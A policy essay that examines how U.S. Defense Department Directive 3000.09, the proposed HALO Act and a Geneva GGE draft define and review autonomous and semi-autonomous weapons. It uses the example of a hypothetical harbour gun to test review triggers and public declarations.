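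The military service that wants a weapon is the first to judge its category, and it does not have to consult the Pentagon's working group. Human Rights Watch wanted the Pentagon to clarify who decides whether a weapon needs a review. If a service wrongly treated a weapon as exempt, Congress could not tell from the lists. A yearly count of the weapons under each exemption would show how many the lists leave out, without naming them.

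The exemptions have also grown. In 2012 the Department of Defense exempted supervised weapons only when they defended manned installations or manned platforms. In 2023 it also exempted those defending uncrewed vehicles, even against attacks that are neither time-critical nor massed. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this addition made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

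### Where the boundaries blur

A semi-autonomous weapon may engage a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. A general class of targets, or a type such as one model of tank, does not count. The harbour gun would be semi-autonomous if it could fire only at boats its operator had selected, such as "the four boats now approaching from the north", but not if the operator could select "uncrewed boats".

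Such groups can break up. In Just Security, Noah Tan describes a drone swarm that a brigade launches against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected or just any tank they find. The directive does not specify how long a selection lasts or how far a group may spread. A state could declare that a selection lapses once the group breaks up, which would give the public information that the label leaves out.

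Waiting does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. Before the 2023 revision, the Council on Foreign Relations explained that a loitering munition is not autonomous if it waits for a good moment to hit a target that a person has chosen. A similar drone would be autonomous if its crew sent it to find and attack any radar in an area.

Missiles that lock onto a target after launch are a harder case. The directive counts such a missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in view when its seeker turns on. The label depends on where and when the crew fires. In an empty sea the missile will probably find the ship the operator chose, but in a crowded strait the same missile with the same software might home in on a ferry. The crew's tactics are kept secret as operational detail, so the public cannot judge how well the label fits.

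The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" are common in public debate but do not appear in the directive. The directive requires that the operator of a supervised weapon be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so a stop button alone is not enough. If an update gave the harbour gun's operator two seconds instead of 20, officials might still speak of a human on the loop, but the gun would arguably no longer meet the definition. Similarly, an operator who has to approve a new target every second is in the loop but has hardly more influence than one who merely fails to press stop.

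The word "select" is also ambiguous. Heather Roff, a researcher on these weapons, asked in an older interview with the Future of Life Institute, a technology-risk nonprofit, whether it meant "detect" or "select". The 2023 directive defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", so spotting a boat does not count as selecting it. The definition is less clear about who has selected the target when software ranks ten boats and an operator accepts the first without looking at the others.

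American policy and the Geneva text differ most over weapons with a switchable autonomous mode. The directive treats a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes as autonomous, and exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode in which it is *intended* to be autonomous. The Geneva characterisation depends on capability instead. Senator Schiff's HALO Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, also uses capability, and would exempt only semi-autonomous weapons "without capability" to work as autonomous ones.

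Suppose the navy had bought a semi-autonomous harbour gun, and the contractor had included software that would let the gun choose its own targets but had left it switched off. If nobody intended to use that software, the gun could stay exempt under the directive. Under the HALO Act it would lose the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, and in Geneva it would already count as autonomous. Even "capability" becomes hard to apply if the software isn't installed but engineers could install it in a minute.

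The HALO Act's definition of an autonomous weapon also has an unclear boundary. It covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, whereas the directive uses "select and engage". Read literally, the "or" could cover a missile that steers itself to a ship its operator has chosen, although the bill elsewhere calls such weapons semi-autonomous.

### Should the Pentagon redraw its definitions?

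Tan's article, published in July 2026 while the Pentagon was supposed to be revising the directive, argues for updating it rather than overhauling it. He wants the Pentagon to explain how its categories apply to existing weapons, including awkward cases such as the scattered tanks, and to address AI that is less directly involved in firing. Scale AI, an American company, promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out several steps of an operation and propose courses of action to commanders. Tan finds it unclear where this would fall in the present categories. He adds that future weapons may be parts of a network, with the autonomy no longer mainly in any single weapon.

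His main reason is that specialists are no longer the only people arguing about these weapons, and voters, companies and congressional committees cannot judge a policy if they mean different things by the same words. This has already happened. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on the subject at the Pentagon, write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that the Pentagon's break with Anthropic was partly about wording, with the company speaking of "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon of "autonomous weapon systems". Horowitz and Kahn would rather ask how autonomous a weapon is than whether it is autonomous, because autonomy comes in degrees and depends partly on how people choose to use the weapon.

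However, stable definitions let readers compare statements made in different years. If the Pentagon changed a definition in 2027, a fall in the number of autonomous weapons the next year might reflect only the new wording. Before the last revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called a broad rewrite unnecessary and reported that the Pentagon and a commission chartered by Congress agreed. It recommended smaller repairs, such as removing mention of an official post that no longer existed. The categories also depend on what the operator does, so they do not go out of date each time engineers adopt a new technique.

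New wording may not clear up confusion about what a policy allows. A former Pentagon official recalled in War on the Rocks that campaigners seemed to think the department was stockpiling killer robots under the 2012 directive, while many people inside the Pentagon believed autonomous weapons were prohibited. The official saw this as a reason to update the text, but the confusion continued after the update.

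The Pentagon could address most of Tan's concerns, without changing the boundaries of any category, by publishing examples of how it would classify the scattered tanks, the dormant software and the two-second stop button. The examples could go in the guidance on applying the directive, which is already the responsibility of the under secretary for policy. They might teach contractors how to stay just inside an exemption, but contractors can often ask their military customers about this in private, an option the public doesn't have.

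### Three versions of the harbour gun

Suppose the harbour navy follows American policy and changes its gun twice.

In the first version, the gun stands on the quay and an operator watches it over a cable. Because it defends an installation under an operator's supervision, it is exempt from the senior review, and the model declaration is true.

Two years later, the navy bolts the gun to an uncrewed patrol boat that circles inside the buoys, and the operator supervises it by radio. The gun stays in the same category because it still protects the port, and the exemption extends to networked defence by a weapon that is not at the installation. If the navy says instead that the gun protects the patrol boat, the exemption added in 2023 applies. Either way, the directive requires a legal review of the modification and suitable new tests, but no senior review.

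Most of the declaration could remain true, but some of it would no longer be reliable. The navy measured the software's mistakes with cameras on a fixed mount, and operators stopped the gun over a cable in the trials. Suppose that on a rolling boat the software takes 0.6 per cent of crewed boats for uncrewed ones, up from 0.2 per cent, and that radio delays cut the share of mistakes that operators stop from nine in ten to seven in ten. With 500 crewed boats straying into the active zone each year, the number the gun fires on is

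500 × 0.006 × 0.3 = 0.9 a year

compared with 0.1 before. The danger to fishermen has risen ninefold and the label is the same. The claim that the navy tested the gun in all the conditions in which commanders may use it is false until testers repeat the trials at sea. The sentence about the failed link is still true, but the navy has a weaker case for publishing it now that the link is a radio that attackers can jam.

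When attackers do start jamming the radio, the navy updates the software. In this third version, the patrol boat no longer shuts the gun down when the link fails. It leaves the zone and hunts uncrewed boats until contact returns. No operator can intervene in that mode, so the exemptions for supervised weapons no longer apply. The update modifies a weapon that has never had a senior review, so the gun now needs one unless the navy obtains a waiver. This is the first version of the gun that belongs in the lists of reviewed weapons that go to Congress.

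The old declaration's most important statements are now false. The operator cannot always stop the gun, the gun can fire outside the buoys, and it does not stop when the link fails. The statements are false even if the link has not failed yet, because they tell people at sea what the gun will do if it does. If the navy had published only the label "operator-supervised", officials might have kept using it, since an operator is still watching on any ordinary day.

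| Version | US category | Senior review? | Is the model declaration still true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed on the quay, supervised by cable | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, exempt | Yes |
| On an uncrewed patrol boat, supervised by radio | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, exempt while it only defends | Partly: the test results are out of date |
| Hunts outside the zone when the link fails | Autonomous, with an unsupervised mode | Yes, before formal development and before fielding | No |

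The Geneva characterisation covers all three versions, so a state that had announced only that it owned a lethal autonomous weapon system would not need to correct its statement.

The HALO Act would treat the versions differently. A supervised gun defending an installation would lose its exemption if its engagement zone included densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure, as a zone in a busy port might. Officials would then have to certify that the gun could tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects in cluttered surroundings. The bill does not place this limit on the exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vessels. The navy could therefore describe the second version as protection for the patrol boat, move the gun closer to a marina, and avoid the review that the fixed gun needed.

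The bill's rule on lost communications would forbid the third version. The 2012 directive had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, but the 2023 text omits it. A weapon that chose new targets after losing contact would still normally need a senior review, because it would not be semi-autonomous. But readers can no longer learn from the directive what such a weapon must not do, only who must approve it.

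### What triggers a fresh review?

Under the directive, a weapon that has passed the senior review needs another if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved version. The difference must also take it outside the scope of the earlier approval. If officials had approved a gun for "the defence of ports against small craft", engineers could change much of the weapon without leaving that scope. The HALO Act lists the same five subjects, but it uses "materially differ" and omits the condition about scope, so a broadly worded approval would exempt fewer changes from a new review.

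Both rules apply to variants of weapons that have already passed the review. Moving the harbour gun to the patrol boat would trigger neither rule, because the fixed gun was exempt under the directive and had never been reviewed.

The retesting rule is broader and applies even to exempt weapons. After a weapon's first operational tests, the U.S. Department of Defense requires "appropriate" testing of any further changes to check that they have not weakened critical safety features. Testers look for new "operating states" and for changes in how the weapon moves between them. The harbour gun's states might be waiting, tracking, firing and stopped. Previously, if its link failed in any of the first three states, the gun stopped. The third version adds a hunting state, which the gun enters instead when the link fails. The new state needs its own tests, and the new transition may require testers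 to assess the whole weapon again.

The Congressional Research Service interprets the rule as covering changes that result from machine learning. Retraining the gun's software on new pictures might change which boats the gun fires on without changing its list of states. The general duty to test changes would still apply, but testers would have to decide how much testing was appropriate.

Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS in Geneva, states should review modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. The third harbour version clearly qualifies. The second probably does too, because the gun's shells would land in new places, but a navy could argue that it had changed only the mount. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the draft of the final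 report that August for preserving the group's carefully crafted wording. Before the report was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record its understanding that the elements do not in themselves create new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

| Rule | Change that triggers it | Weapons covered | Who judges the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive, senior review | One of five subjects "substantially" differs and falls outside the earlier approval | Weapons that have passed the review | The service first, then the senior officials if it applies |
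| Directive, retesting | Any further change, with "appropriate" tests | All weapons under the directive, exempt or not | The service and the Pentagon's testing director |
| HALO Act, new approval | One of the same five subjects "materially" differs | Weapons that have passed the review | The Pentagon |
| Geneva draft | "Significant impact" on targeting functions or effects | Lethal autonomous weapon systems | Each state for itself |

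None of these texts gives a number or a test for deciding when a change is large enough. Small updates can also add up. If each of ten updates cut the harbour operator's remaining time to react by a tenth, 20 seconds would shrink to about seven, though no single update would look significant. The directive and the HALO Act deal with this fairly well for weapons that have passed the review, because they compare the modified weapon with the version officials approved. The Geneva draft refers to modifications of "existing" weapons, so a state could compare each update only with the version before it.

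The size of an update is also a poor guide to its effect. Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that a small change to a model's training data can shift its behaviour in ways that are hard to understand, and that testing and checking a model can take longer than the supplier needs to produce the next one. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies to give advice on request, so that review continues alongside development. This may well produce better weapons, but if review never ends, there is no point at which a ministry can tell the public that a particular weapon has passed.

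In all these cases, the state that owns the weapon decides which changes are significant. If the Pentagon decides that a change is substantial, the new approval should appear in a report to Congress. If it decides otherwise, neither the directive nor the reporting laws require it to tell Congress or the public. If that decision is wrong, a changed weapon stays in use under an old approval. The Pentagon could publish how many modifications officials considered each year and how many they sent for a new review. A ratio of 200 to one would give legislators a reason to ask for examples in private, though it would not prove that officials were careless, since most updates are minor.

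### Keeping a declaration up to date

The model declaration worked better than the label because it describes what the gun does. "If the operator's link to the gun fails, the gun stops firing" became false on the day the navy installed the hunting software, and anyone who knew about the update could point to that sentence. A description of functions also helps answer Horowitz and Kahn's question about how autonomous a weapon is. But it takes more work to write than a label, and readers would find a hundred descriptions harder to compare. It also reveals more, since the sentence about the link, unlike the label "operator-supervised", helps an attacker with a jammer. A state could publish both, using the label for counting and the description for other purposes.

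The navy could date and number each public declaration to show which version of the gun it describes. It would issue declaration 2 only when a sentence in declaration 1 had stopped being true or the evidence for it had gone out of date. This would be better than publishing the software's own version numbers, which would change even after a corrected spelling mistake and would show an enemy how often engineers update the gun. The classified annex would list the software versions that each declaration covers, and a cleared inspector could compare that list with the gun's logs. The public would still depend on the navy to notice that a sentence had become false.

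Networks make this harder because an update to the port authority's radar, if the gun takes data from it, could change which boats the gun fires on while the gun's own software stayed the same. Aurel Sari warns in EJIL: Talk! that, under the new Geneva characterisation, equipment that is not itself a weapon might need a legal review because it can feed data into an attack. States may resist reviewing every radar and weather station on those grounds. The navy could limit the problem in its declaration by listing in the annex the version of any outside system that helps to select targets.

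With an expiry date, a declaration lapses even if nobody withdraws it. The navy might state that its text expires after 12 months unless the port commander signs it again. Readers would then know that an unrenewed assurance from three years ago no longer counts, and they could notice a missing renewal without learning what had changed. But the commander may come to sign out of habit, and a declaration can be wrong for most of a year before it expires. A lapse caused only by late paperwork may also alarm a rival. In wartime, a government that let all its declarations expire together would reveal less about any one weapon, but its citizens would have no current declarations to read.

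Public notice of a change would be quicker. The HALO Act offers a partial model, since it would require the Pentagon to publish changes to its AI principles 30 days before they took effect. For the harbour gun, a notice could say which part of the declaration had changed and leave out how the engineers had done it:

> Declaration 3 replaces declaration 2 on 1 October. If the operator's link fails, the gun may now leave the marked zone and fire on boats that its software classifies as uncrewed. No operator can stop it until the link returns. Commanders may still use it only against uncrewed boats. This declaration expires in 12 months.

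Frequent notices also carry a risk, because an enemy can compare their timing with its own actions. Suppose attackers put a dummy at the wheel of an explosive boat, and a week later the navy announces a change to how the gun recognises targets. The attackers can infer that the navy noticed the trick and thinks it has fixed the problem. If no notice appears, they may infer that the trick still works. The same risk applies to any notice that closely follows a change in enemy countermeasures, one of the five subjects that can trigger a new senior review.

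The navy could make the connection harder to see by publishing on fixed dates, say once a quarter, whether or not anything had changed. Every notice would state whether there had been a change to the zone, the types of target, the operator's power to stop the gun or the gun's behaviour after a lost link. The navy would record routine retraining only in the annex, unless it made the published error rate out of date. An attacker would then have much less to match against its own attempts, but readers might wait up to three months for a correction.

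That delay is acceptable for a revised error rate but not for the third version of the gun. Fishermen outside the buoys need to be warned before the boat can chase a target among them, but an enemy could learn from the same notice that jamming the link will send an armed boat out of the port. A rival could jam it when the fishing fleet was nearby, hoping for an accident. If the navy decided that the notice was too dangerous to publish, it could keep the second version, which stops when the link fails, and spend the money on a radio that is harder to jam.
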